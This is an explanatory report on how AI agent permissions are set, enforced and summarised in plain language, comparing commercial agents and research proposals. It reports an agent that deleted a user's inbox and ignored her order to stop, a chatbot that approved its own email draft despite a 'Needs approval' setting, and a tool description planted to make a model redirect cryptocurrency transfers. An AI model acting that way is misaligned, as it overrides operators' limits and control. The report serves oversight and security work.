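# Plain-language summaries of AI agent permissions, and whether people understand them

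## Agent permissions, policy files and plain-language summaries

In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, on someone's behalf. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending a message or making a payment. Permissions limit those calls. Many are written in a policy file, a machine-readable list of rules on which actions the agent may take on which resources. A permission summary restates that policy in plain language, so that the operator (the person who sets up, supervises or answers for the agent) doesn't have to work through the file to learn what the agent can read, change, send, spend or delete.

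Telling an agent in ordinary words to be careful is different from giving it a permission rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program around the model enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt only shape what the model tries to do. A permission summary therefore has to start from what the software enforces, however firmly someone has worded the instructions.

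### Where an agent's limits come from

Four things bound what an agent can do, and they are often in different hands.

The agent program has rules of its own. In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and may add a pattern in parentheses, so one rule can cover every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and another only those that begin with a given word. Claude Code stores these rules in settings files, and who a rule applies to depends on which file it is in.

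Many tools come from outside the agent program, through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced the current version in July. The agent program requests a list of tools from the server, the model picks one, and the program sends the call. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to change this list over time, or to limit it to the tools that the caller's access rights permit. Yan points out that no central authority checks that a tool's name and description cover everything the tool does.

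Under the Model Context Protocol, server authors can attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data or that it may destroy data. The protocol treats a tool without hints as potentially destructive. Its maintainers (2026) warned in a March post on the hints that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs.

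Online services set limits too, through scopes, which are named bundles of access that one service grants to another program. Services usually grant them through OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes OAuth as a way for a third-party application to obtain limited access to a service, for example with the approval of the person who owns the data. Google offers one Gmail scope that covers reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all of a person's mail. A narrower scope covers the same actions except immediate permanent deletion, and another covers only sending. Google tells developers to request the broadest scope only if their application needs to delete mail immediately, bypassing the trash.

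Finally, an agent runs under a computer account, and any program it starts can normally open whatever that account can open, unless a sandbox restricts it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for the sandbox, which limits where commands can write, and the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop to ask for permission. The default sandbox blocks network access. Users who turn network access on can also enable a separate feature that restricts traffic according to a list of allowed and denied sites. This list also applies to scripts and any further programs that a command starts.

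An agent's declared access is what its policy, manifest or description says it can do. Its effective access is what it can actually do once all the rules, scopes, accounts and technical limits combine. A summary drawn from one policy file covers declared access, which may be narrower or broader than effective access. For example, a scope may be wider than the rules, or a rule may permit something for which the account has no rights.

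### The office assistant

This section uses an invented office assistant as an example. It works with files on a company computer and is connected to one employee's mail. A single scope, much like Google's broadest mail scope, lets it read, send and delete messages. The rest of its policy is short.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read files in the Projects folder | Allow |
| Read files in Projects/payroll | Deny |
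| Write files | Ask |
| Run scripts | Allow |
| Search mail | Allow |
| Send mail | Ask |
| Delete mail | No rule |
| Any tool not on the list | Ask, by default |

Allow means the action runs without further approval, ask means it waits for a person to decide, and deny means the program blocks it. The words for these outcomes vary. OpenAI's Codex uses allow, prompt and forbidden, and participants in Yan's study chose among allow, ask and never.

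Ask is the least settled of the three, because products differ on who answers. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot they set a mail tool to "Needs approval", but the chatbot approved the action itself and created an email draft without asking anyone. When questioned, it replied that it had inferred permission from the request. Codex also has an automatic reviewer, but as an explicit setting that the user can turn off. For the office assistant, ask means that a person decides.

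A policy needs an order of precedence to determine which rule applies when rules overlap. When the office assistant tries to open a spreadsheet in Projects/payroll, the request matches both the rule that allows reading in Projects and the rule that denies reading in payroll. In this assistant's policy, deny overrides ask and ask overrides allow, so it can't open the spreadsheet.

The order matters more once someone adds exceptions. Suppose a manager wants the assistant to see the holiday calendar, which is in the payroll folder, and adds a rule that allows reading that one file. The assistant still can't read it, because the deny rule also matches and deny overrides allow, though many people would expect the more specific rule to win. Claude Code works this way too, and Anthropic states that an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule, however narrow the allow rule is. Similarly,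 if an employee tires of approving every saved draft and adds a rule that allows writing in a drafts folder, the prompts continue because the ask rule on writing still matches. A summary that just turned each line of the file into a sentence would be wrong in both cases, since it would list a permission that never takes effect.

Codex also applies the most restrictive matching rule, as does the experimental system Yan built, but not every product does. In the product described on Docker's *Permissions* page, ask rules from an agent's author are only advisory, and the general mode the user has chosen overrides them. Ask rules that the user sets during a session always produce a prompt. The same word in two policy files can therefore lead to different behaviour, so whoever writes the summary has to know which product will read the file.

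Two more features of the policy are easy to miss. First, no rule covers deleting mail, but the scope includes it, so the default applies and the assistant can delete mail once a person approves. (If the employee had granted Google's narrower scope, the assistant could not permanently delete mail even with approval.) Second, the payroll rule covers only reading. A request to write a file into Projects/payroll falls under the ask rule alone, so a person can approve it. Claude Code would refuse that request because its rules against reading a path also block its editing and writing tools on that path, but the office assistant's policy makes no such link. The permission to run scripts also gives the assistant wider access than the table suggests, since a script may open files that the assistant's reading tool cannot.

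### When people see permission information, and who they are

Operators meet permission information at three moments, and the text available at each covers a different amount.

A standing summary describes the whole policy and is always available to read. For the office assistant, it would include the payroll rule, the mail scope and the default, even if the assistant never did anything they applied to. Claude Code has a standing list in a dialog that shows every rule and the file it comes from, though in rule syntax rather than plain language.

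An installation notice appears when someone connects the agent to a service. In its version, Google asks the user to validate the scopes that an application requests. The employee learns that the assistant could read, send and delete mail. The notice describes the scope but not the agent program's rules, so the employee doesn't learn from it that sending mail will need approval.

A permission prompt appears while the agent works and covers one action. In Claude Code, a typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, a notice that the command requires approval, and the possible answers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that applications show people the inputs of a tool call before sending it, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. For the office assistant, those inputs would be the recipient and text of a message. Servers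 can also request the user's confirmation in the middle of a tool call. Earlier versions of MCP required a connection to stay open for this, but the July version does not. Supabase, a database company that could not easily support the older method, plans to use the new one to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

Answering a permission prompt can also change the policy. In Claude Code, a user can approve a command and choose not to be asked again, which saves a new allow rule that applies in later sessions on the same project. Any earlier standing summary is then out of date, and the user may not think of their answer as editing a policy.

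Readers also differ in what they need to know. Yan studied people without a software background who supervise agents on errands such as mail, travel and purchases, and distinguished them from developers who use coding agents. An everyday user of the office assistant wants to know whether it can see salaries or send something embarrassing, and has little use for a tool's name. A developer needs to know which rule fires and why, in order to fix it. An administrator is responsible for many people's agents and needs to know which limits nobody at a lower level can remove. In Claude Code, for example, if an organisation sets a connector's tool to "ask", a developer's own "allow" rule for that tool has no effect.

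Michael and Roesner similarly distinguish product-level permissions, which are the same for every user of an agent, from user-level permissions. Their example is a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would block a traveller from booking through a small specialist agency, but would still let the agent share the details of someone who never wants them sent. When several people set rules for one agent, a summary for any of them has to combine all their rules.

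### Judging a summary

A permission summary is good if it matches the policy, readers understand it, and it helps them make better decisions. Meeting one of these criteria does not guarantee meeting the others.

A summary is faithful to the extent that the actions it lists as allowed and forbidden match the policy. The line "Asks before it uses your mail" in a summary of the office assistant would be easy to understand but false, because the assistant searches mail without asking. Software that translates policies can make this kind of mistake too. Yan used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as deleting or sending, and then simulated a user who had forbidden one kind of action at a time. The system failed to stop 14% of the forbidden tools. Yan had picked many of the test tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the rate for ordinary tools may well be lower.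 Still, a user who had read "never deletes anything" would have had no way to notice the exceptions.

Comprehension is a reader's ability to say correctly whether the agent can take a given action, which is not the same as feeling informed. Suppose the summary reads: "Searches your mail. Asks before sending. Deletion has no rule of its own, so the default applies." Each sentence is true, but someone who reads it quickly may conclude that the agent cannot delete mail, since nothing appears to permit it. In fact, the default allows deletion after one approval. Researchers studying Android phone permissions found the same problem long before there were agents. The only way to find out whether readers have misunderstood a summary is to ask them about particular actions and check their answers against the policy.

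Even accurate, readable text may not change people's decisions. In Yan's experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task the person had given. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 participants who had to approve each action separately approved overreach 40% of the time. Twelve of them let the agent read their recent bank transactions, which the task did not authorize.

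That figure is not a clean measure of the third question. Yan asked participants how well they felt they understood but did not test them on the descriptions, so some approvals may have come from people who had not taken in what they read. Other approvals may have been sensible. The overreach action that participants approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight (30 of 34 agreed), and a traveller might be glad of the call even without having asked for it. Yan therefore distinguishes between two standards, whether the task required the action and whether the person wanted the agent to take actions of that kind. Anyone who claims that a summary improves decisions has to say which standard they are using, because people may approve an action that they want but the task does not require.

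## What agent products tell people about access today

Agent products explain access through menus, modes and prompts. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents with 21 proposed systems, nearly all from research papers. For each, they asked how a person states what the agent may do and what the software then does with that statement.

The 21 proposals were selected from 30 candidates, which were collected between April and early June 2026 by following citations from well-known papers and surveys. Each selected proposal deals with tool-calling agents and lets individual users set permissions.

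The five products were Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Michael and Roesner opened a new account for each product. Where they could, they granted a little access (a Gmail account made for the purpose, or one folder) and asked the agent to do tasks that this access should allow. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then revoked the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

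### From a user's choice to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner sort the systems by how the user specifies a permission, how the system derives its internal rules from that, and how it enforces them. Depending on the system, an employee who wants to keep the office assistant out of the payroll folder might pick "never" from a short menu, write the request as a sentence, fill in a structured rule, label data as private, or write a small program. Five of the 21 proposals require no user input and predict the policy from context.

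A user can lose sight of the policy during derivation, when the system turns their choices or words into rules. Some systems use a menu choice as is or translate it with fixed code. Turning a sentence into rules usually takes an AI model, and some systems use a model to predict permissions from the user's request or past decisions. By Michael and Roesner's classification, ten of the 21 proposals use AI to predict or compile rules in at least one of their modes. In those systems, a screen that repeats the user's sentence isn't a permission summary, because the rules the software checks may differ from it.

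An agent's permissions can be enforced by ordinary program code, which gives the same answer every time, by an AI model that judges each action, or by a person who approves actions as they come up. Michael and Roesner found no enforcement mechanism in one proposal beyond the agent's own compliance. They also categorize Claude Cowork as relying on the agent's compliance, along with prompts to the user.

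All 21 proposals aim for at least one of three things: little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment. None fully achieves all three. For anyone writing a summary, it may matter more that only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. In most of these systems, a user who learns from a summary that the agent can do too much would have no clear way to fix it.

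### Constant prompts or hidden review

The commercial products did better on later changes, but they tended either to ask the user about action after action or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn the prompts off or approve anything in advance. Even approval did not guarantee that it would act. When they asked it to send an email worded like an attack on an AI system, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. The summary "can send email once you approve" would therefore have slightly overstated what it would do.

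The Claude chatbot asked users about some actions and approved others itself. In one case it drafted an email without the user's approval, which Michael and Roesner reproduced at least three times in June and July and reported to Anthropic on 2 July. The available settings were "Needs approval", "Always allow" and "Blocked", and none of them ensured that a user could personally approve every draft.

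When Claude Cowork asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning about how long the permission would last was wrong. An ordinary user would have had little reason to doubt it. New tasks started without the permission, but the old task kept it and could use it again if reopened. The only ways Michael and Roesner found to revoke folder access permanently were through the operating system, where it had such a feature, or by uninstalling the app.

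ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. Michael and Roesner could not approve or deny the agent's actions, and it could open Gmail without permission, although chat mode required it. A permission summary for this agent would have had no policy set by the user to describe.

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, can show the user a plan to approve before it starts. According to Anthropic, it then works within that plan, asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file, and cannot make purchases or permanently delete files. When people use it through Cowork's side panel, it asks before each action instead of showing a plan.

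Michael and Roesner examined five products from only two companies. All five are closed-source, so they studied them from the outside, and some of the behaviour may vary from run to run because a language model makes the decision. They judged the screens themselves and did not test whether other people understood them. Their findings are therefore good evidence of how the settings behaved in early summer, but weaker evidence of what users believed about them. Both vendors have since changed their products.

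### Claude Code

Claude Code was not among the five walkthroughs, but it shows most clearly where Anthropic is heading. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March, when the default was still to ask before every file write and shell command. Auto mode hands those decisions to a second model, which reviews actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the starting mode for most subscribers from 14 August, partly on the grounds that users approved 97% of prompts anyway. By November, current versions started interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, except for organisations under a health-privacy configuration. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps.

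This partly addresses the complaint about hidden review, because Claude Code names the mode, shows it in a status bar and lets the user switch back to Manual mode with a keystroke. It also means the product makes more decisions automatically, so fewer people will learn what the agent can do by answering prompts.

Claude Code shows users little about permissions beforehand. The first time a session starts in auto mode by default, it displays a notice that links to the documentation. Users who want to see the rules can open the permissions dialog, which has a tab for the classifier's rules next to their own. Anthropic publishes the default rules in words, and some would fit into a permission summary unchanged, such as "Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session". But there are more than forty default rules, and many concern things only an administrator would recognise, such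 as cluster nodes and DNS records.

In auto mode, Claude Code still prompts the user for actions that match an explicit ask rule, and the first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the working folder. The user can allow or block all such reads from then on, or decide only for this one. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code shows a notification and adds the action to a "Recently blocked" list, where the user can approve another attempt. The list doesn't show actions the classifier allowed.

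According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers to save a "don't ask again" rule only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve only that one action.

Auto mode also makes the settings file a less reliable guide to the agent's behaviour. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. The file itself doesn't change. If it allows every shell command, someone summarising the file alone would report that all of them run without review, which is true in Manual mode but not in auto mode.

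Users can set limits in conversation that a summary built from the policy file would miss. If someone types "don't push", Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to upload code, even where its default rules would allow them. But Claude Code does not save this as a rule. The classifier checks the conversation for the instruction each time, and the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. A summary that included the limit might therefore stop being true later in the same session. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to add a deny rule.

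### Codex

Of the three products, Codex has text that most resembles a permission summary. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, reproduces the English descriptions that users see for each mode. In the default mode, Codex can read and edit files in the current workspace and run routine local commands, and it asks before using the internet or going beyond the workspace. Below this description, the page lists the three technical settings that produce the behaviour, so a developer can check the description against the configuration. The description of full access is just as direct: without approval, the agent can edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access.

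These descriptions cover only the mode. They don't mention connected apps or MCP servers, which a person's setup may also include. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that Codex can also ask before it calls an outside tool labelled as having side effects, and always asks if the tool is labelled as destructive. That protection relies on the tool's author having labelled it honestly. "Workspace" is also wider than it sounds, because it includes temporary folders as well as the folder the user is working in. A status command lists the folders it includes.

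While the agent works, the user answers approval requests or turns on Codex's automatic reviewer. Michael and Roesner noted that a user cannot turn the reviewer on for only some tools within a session. In the Codex app, each review appears as an item with a status such as "Approved" or "Denied", and can include a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action. This makes the review much easier to follow than the silent approval in the Claude chatbot. Turning the reviewer on does not enlarge the sandbox, and OpenAI still sends the user any request to operate another application on the screen.

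After Codex has acted, organisations can check logs that record each approval decision and whether it came from a person or the configuration. These logs are off by default and meant for technical staff. OpenAI says its own security team uses them, with the help of an AI agent, to work out whether an unusual event was expected behaviour, a mistake or something worse. An everyday user who wanted to know what Codex did yesterday would probably find the logs hard to use.

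### ChatGPT

Since the walkthroughs, OpenAI has changed the aspect of ChatGPT's chat mode that Michael and Roesner criticised. By September, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* listed up to four levels for connected apps: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. Users can now approve some actions in advance, and can sometimes choose "Always allow" on the approval card itself. OpenAI marks "allow all actions" as elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu.

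The third level is hard to summarize accurately in one sentence because OpenAI doesn't define "low-risk" exactly. It gives examples of actions that may need more review, such as sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase, and says higher-risk actions "may require confirmation or be denied". An employee who chose this level for the office assistant could expect to be asked before it sent mail, but couldn't be sure, and would have to guess whether it would ask before an action like moving a message to another folder.

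The labels have varied. In July, OpenAI told workspace administrators that the options might include "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". "Important actions" referred to the actions ChatGPT would ask about first, which were those with a meaningful effect elsewhere. The newer label "Allow low-risk actions" instead refers to actions that run without asking. Someone used to the newer labels could easily read "Any changes" as permission to make any change, when it probably meant that ChatGPT would ask before making one.

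When connecting a personal account in ChatGPT, a user first sees the access that the app requests, and OpenAI advises reviewing it before approving the connection. Later, an approval card describes the app and the proposed action. The permission level only determines when ChatGPT asks for approval. OpenAI notes that it gives the app no new access, and that lowering it does not withdraw access already granted. To withdraw access, the user has to disconnect the account.

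### No overview of the whole

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a single screen that lists in plain words everything an agent can access. Claude Code's permissions dialog has the most complete list of rules, but they are in rule syntax. Codex's mode descriptions are in plain words but leave out connected services. ChatGPT's settings show when it will ask for approval, while the outside service's own consent screen shows what ChatGPT can access.

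An employee may not be able to see all the settings that determine what a company's agent can access. OpenAI lists separate workspace controls for whether a plugin is available, whether people may use the underlying app, which members may use it, which of its actions ChatGPT may take, and when ChatGPT must ask. Restricting an app's direct actions does not necessarily stop ChatGPT from retrieving data it has already synchronised from that app. For agents that companies build in ChatGPT, an accurate summary would need to cover the four things that, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, determine what data an agent can reach in practice: the source system's permissions, the app's scopes, the connectors and actions an administrator has enabled, and how the agent signs in.

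Developers' public disclosures don't fill the gap. In the *2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues document the design, capabilities and safety features of 30 agents, using public information and correspondence with the agents' developers. They found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that deployers (the organisations using the system) can understand. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its capabilities and limitations, foreseeable risks and the arrangements for human oversight. The duty depends on how an agent is used, so it would probably cover one that screens job applicants but not one that only files an employee's mail. The article does not specifically require a list of the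 agent's tools or scopes, though it would be hard to describe an agent's capabilities completely without one. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, and they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

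## Listing what the agent can reach

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a single complete list of what an agent can access, so whoever writes a permission summary has to make that list first. They have to collect every source of access, work out what the sources allow together, and separate actions the agent can take without approval from those that need approval and those that are technically impossible. An error in the list carries over into the summary, however clear the wording.

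### Collecting the sources

The writer can start with the agent program's own rules. This requires every settings file that applies, the default for actions that no rule covers, and the session's mode, since some modes suspend rules that are still in the file. The writer then lists the tools, including those from MCP servers, and what each one can do with the options it accepts. For each connected service, the writer notes the scopes the agent currently holds, which may be wider than its tasks require. Finally, the writer records which folders and websites the computer account can reach, and whether a sandbox limits the programs that the agent starts.

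An MCP server on the employee's own computer should be listed twice, once for the tools it offers and once as a running program. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that many such servers run without isolation and with all the operating-system rights of the agent that started them. As of November 2025, Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar programs did not sandbox these servers by default, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025). An employee who connects the assistant to Slack through such a server may not realize that they are also running someone else's code, which can open their files and use any passwords it finds there.

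### Combining the sources

An action usually has to get past several limits. To delete a message, the office assistant needs a mail tool that can delete, a rule or default that allows the call, and a scope that includes deletion. If any of these is missing, the assistant can't delete the message by that route.

But there may be several routes to the same result, and then the loosest route decides. If the assistant's reading tool can't open a file but a script can, the assistant can read the file. This can be written as a small calculation. Count allow as 0, ask as 1 and deny as 2, and count a technical barrier as 2 as well. Take the highest number along each route, then the lowest of those results across all routes. (The numbers for the policy file should already reflect the product's order of precedence.)

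The list should therefore be organized by outcome, such as "reads salary data", with every route to that outcome beside it. A list organized by rule would show only that payroll is denied, even if the agent could reach salary data another way.

### The office assistant's inventory

| Outcome | Routes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads ordinary project files | Reading tool: allow. Script: allow | Runs freely |
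| Reads payroll files | Reading tool: deny. Script: allow | Runs freely through a script, unless the account or a sandbox prevents it |
| Changes files | Writing tool: ask. Script: allow | Runs freely through a script, with the same exception |
| Searches mail | Mail tool: allow | Runs freely |
| Sends mail | Mail tool: ask | Needs approval |
| Deletes mail | Mail tool: ask, by default. The scope includes deletion | Needs approval |
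| Uses a tool that someone connects later | Ask, by default | Needs approval |
| Opens a colleague's mailbox | None. The scope covers one employee's mail | Impossible |

The policy file isn't enough to fill in the payroll row, because the result depends on the employee's computer account. If the employee works in payroll, their account can presumably open the folder, and so can a script unless a sandbox blocks it. An administrator can look up the account's rights, or put a harmless test file in the folder and run a script that tries to open it.

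If the script fails because the assistant's account has no rights to the folder, the assistant can't open the folder by any route, whatever the policy file contains. If it fails only because scripts run in a sandbox, the deny rule is still what blocks the reading tool, and anyone who removes that rule gives the assistant access.

Permission to run scripts also weakens the rule that the agent must ask before writing. "Asks before changing files" is true of the writing tool, but a script could overwrite the same files without a prompt.

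The mail rows also assume that scripts can't get the assistant's mail login. A script with that login and network access could send or delete mail without asking anyone. In the documentation for its own MCP server, the software hosting service GitHub (2026) suggests keeping the access token (a digital key that stands in for a password) in an environment variable or a settings file, and restricting who can open the file. The command it gives for restricting access keeps out other accounts on the computer, but not a script running under the same account.

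### What suppliers' descriptions leave out

The writer has to rely at first on the supplier's description of an outside tool, which the operator may never have seen. Errico and colleagues note that agent programs automatically add these descriptions to the model's instructions, and that many don't show users the details by default.

A description can be accurate and still leave out something important. Errico and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the mail service Postmark that had about 1,500 downloads a week. In September 2025, a new version began secretly copying every outgoing message to an attacker. The description "can send email" was accurate both before and after the change.

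Honest suppliers can also make a tool look narrower than it is. GitHub describes one of its tools as "Manage discussion comments", and only the list of options below that description shows that the tool can delete them. Another tool can create, update and delete labels. The Model Context Protocol's hints don't solve this, because they guarantee nothing and each applies to a whole tool, so the same hint has to cover both adding a comment and deleting it. Anyone who runs GitHub's server locally can also rewrite a tool's description without changing what the tool can do.

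Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of task. Each skill has a SKILL.md file that the agent follows and that people read when deciding whether to use the skill. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (May 2026), Wen scanned 878 SKILL.md files for cybersecurity skills, looking for four cues that might help a reader know what to expect.

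| Cue in the file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| What the skill relies on, such as inputs, tools or prerequisites | 92.1% |
| What it produces | 63.0% |
| Where it does not apply, or what it does not cover | 51.4% |
| An example, such as a sample task or expected output | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% (20 files) |

Wen coded the text by rule and did not test readers, so the figures measure how often certain wording appears, not how many people would understand it. Nobody checked the coding against a manual reading. One of the cues for limits was the phrase "does not", which can appear in sentences unrelated to what a skill covers, so 51.4% may be too high. It could also be too low, because a file could state its limits in words that the rules didn't look for.

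Even a file with all four cues might not disclose which data a skill can reach, because the cues concern what the skill does. Someone making an inventory would often have to read the code that comes with the skill. Wen found this in a small set of six skills for analysing network traffic. Only one gave a concrete sample of its output. For the other five, some detail needed for a first check, such as the exact command or the input format, was only in the code.

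### Broad scopes and overlapping grants

A service may not offer a scope as narrow as the task. According to GitHub's documentation, the tool that reads a file requires the same scope, "repo", as the tool that deletes one. An operator who wants an agent only to read can start the server in read-only mode, which removes the tools that make changes. But the token keeps its full scope, so another program that obtained it could still delete files.

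Tool lists can also overstate access. GitHub (2026) introduced scope filtering in January, so its server now hides tools that a "classic" token doesn't permit. With a "fine-grained" token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub refuses any calls the token doesn't permit. Two employees with the same access could therefore see different lists.

Approving one agent may also give others access. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that 46.4% of 6,137 MCP servers lacked authorisation checks or reused an earlier authorisation for later calls.

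Access is also harder to take away when grants overlap. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an experimental access-control system in which each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for 2026. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission for a year includes its months and days. When the agent makes a call, the application specifies which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts whatever the existing grants cover and allows the call only if nothing remains.

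If a user lets an agent read the calendar for October 2026 and later lets it read the whole year, AC4A keeps both permissions. If the user then removes the October permission, the agent can still read October because the full-year permission covers it. Had the user granted the full-year permission first, AC4A would have flagged the October one as redundant. Sharma and Grossman leave users to manage such overlaps. AC4A can show active permissions as plain sentences, but a user who sees the sentence about October disappear could still wrongly conclude that the agent can no longer read that month. After a permission is removed, someone has to check whether any remaining permission covers the same data.

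A broad permission can also come to cover more data after it is granted. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a calendar application that adds working hours as a new item under each day. Any agent with permission for a day can then see that day's working hours too, without anyone having to approve the added access.

AC4A also relies on each application to report correctly what a call needs. If a calendar reports that a call reads only January but it actually reads until mid-February, AC4A cannot detect the error. Even when every permission is correct, an agent can infer some information it has no permission to see. An agent that can see only this week's calendar may find an event marked "weekly" and infer that it will also happen next week.

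### Tool lists that change

An inventory can also go out of date without the operator changing anything. In November 2025, Errico and colleagues reported that GitHub's official MCP server offered over 90 tools, including some that deleted files and logs. GitHub's documentation for a version released in June 2026 lists 83 distinct tools, plus four available only when GitHub hosts the server.

The smaller number doesn't mean an agent can do less, because GitHub has been merging tools. In late October 2025, it announced that one tool would replace the separate ones for creating and updating an issue (GitHub, 2025). A count of tools is therefore a poor measure of access, though it gives an idea of how much there is to read.

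Few operators will need all of those tools. GitHub (2025) had cut its server's default set earlier that October. In the June version, the default set still contains about 40 tools, including one that deletes files. Operators can instead pick individual tools by name.

Errico and colleagues, who work for security companies, write that almost all agent programs make new tools available as soon as a server adds them, though they cite no survey for this. If a server added a tool for deleting whole projects, agents would gain it without the user's approval. The office assistant would still ask before using it, because its default is to ask, but an agent whose policy allows everything from that server could use it without asking.

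Merging tools may also break existing rules. If a policy file requires approval for a tool that creates issues, and the supplier merges that tool into another with a different name, the rule may no longer match anything. GitHub keeps old names working when it renames a tool, but whether the rule still applies depends on the agent program.

An inventory therefore needs a date and a saved copy of the tool list, so that someone can compare the saved list with the current one when the server changes. Errico and colleagues recommend blocking any new tool until a user or administrator has reviewed it, and showing a clear notice if the agent tries to use it. A summary would then stay correct until someone deliberately changed the access.

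### Manifests, and who writes them

Much of this work would be unnecessary if suppliers published reliable lists of the access their tools need. AgentBound proposes such lists for MCP servers. The server's developer writes a manifest of the general capabilities it needs, chosen from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files, running commands or connecting to the internet. When an agent starts the server, the user approves specific folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a sandboxed container that blocks any access that the manifest and the user don't both allow.

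Bühler and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes documentation for a software project. One server's manifest declares that the server reads and writes files, and the user narrows this to reading the project folder and writing a single README file. For a permission summary, the user's choices are more useful than the manifest. Bühler and colleagues also had language models generate manifests for 296 popular servers, and found that 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files. A summary that listed only such general permissions would be much the same for many servers.

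The generated manifests were fairly accurate, but the evidence for the headline figure of 80.9% is thin. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not respond. The figure appears to come from 21 clear verdicts, 17 of them favourable. In a separate check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated versions matched theirs on 787 of 816 points. Some of those matches were easy, such as a server not needing a camera.

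Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifest had left out. In AgentBound, someone would probably notice such an omission, because the container blocks the missing capability and part of the server stops working. If someone wrote a summary from the same manifest but didn't use the container, the agent would keep the access and readers wouldn't know.

AgentBound can't stop misuse of access that the user has approved. In one test, the description of a server for telling the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. The container did not prevent this because the transfers stayed within the permitted access. Similarly, an inventory can show that an agent is able to transfer money, but not who might trick it into doing so.

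The second proposal, from *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026), is for website owners to publish a file called agent-permissions.json that declares how agents may use their pages. An owner could forbid agents to click a certain button, require them to get a person's confirmation before following links, or limit them to ten posts an hour. The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending users direct messages.

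Agents follow the standard voluntarily, much as search engines do with robots.txt, the file in which websites list pages that automated programs should not visit. Marro and colleagues deliberately left enforcement out of the standard, partly because many small sites couldn't manage it. But they wrote a software library that lets an agent's browser check the rules about buttons and forms before each click and block clicks the site forbids. The guidelines in ordinary language are only added to the model's instructions.

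A site's ban on agents clicking "Post" counts as a barrier in the inventory only if the agent's browser checks the file that states the ban. Otherwise, the entry should record that the agent can post and that the site's owner has asked agents not to.

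## Writing the summary from the policy

Once the inventory is complete, a person or a program has to turn it into sentences. A program can print one fixed sentence for each rule. A language model can write free text. Or the writer can sort the agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and write one line for each consequence. The three drafts of the office assistant's summary below use only its policy file, which is all that many programs would have. Comparing them with the inventory shows where each goes wrong.

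### One sentence per rule

The simplest method uses a template with gaps for the parts of a rule. Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 49 publications on producing access-control policies, and describe an interface in which administrators write rules by completing "{Subject} can {Action} {Target}". A program can also work in the other direction and fill the gaps from an existing rule. With variants for ask and deny, the office assistant's policy becomes:

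- The assistant can read files in Projects.
- The assistant cannot read files in Projects/payroll.
- The assistant must ask before it writes files.
- The assistant can run scripts.
- The assistant can search mail.
- The assistant must ask before it sends mail.
- The assistant must ask before it uses any tool not on this list.

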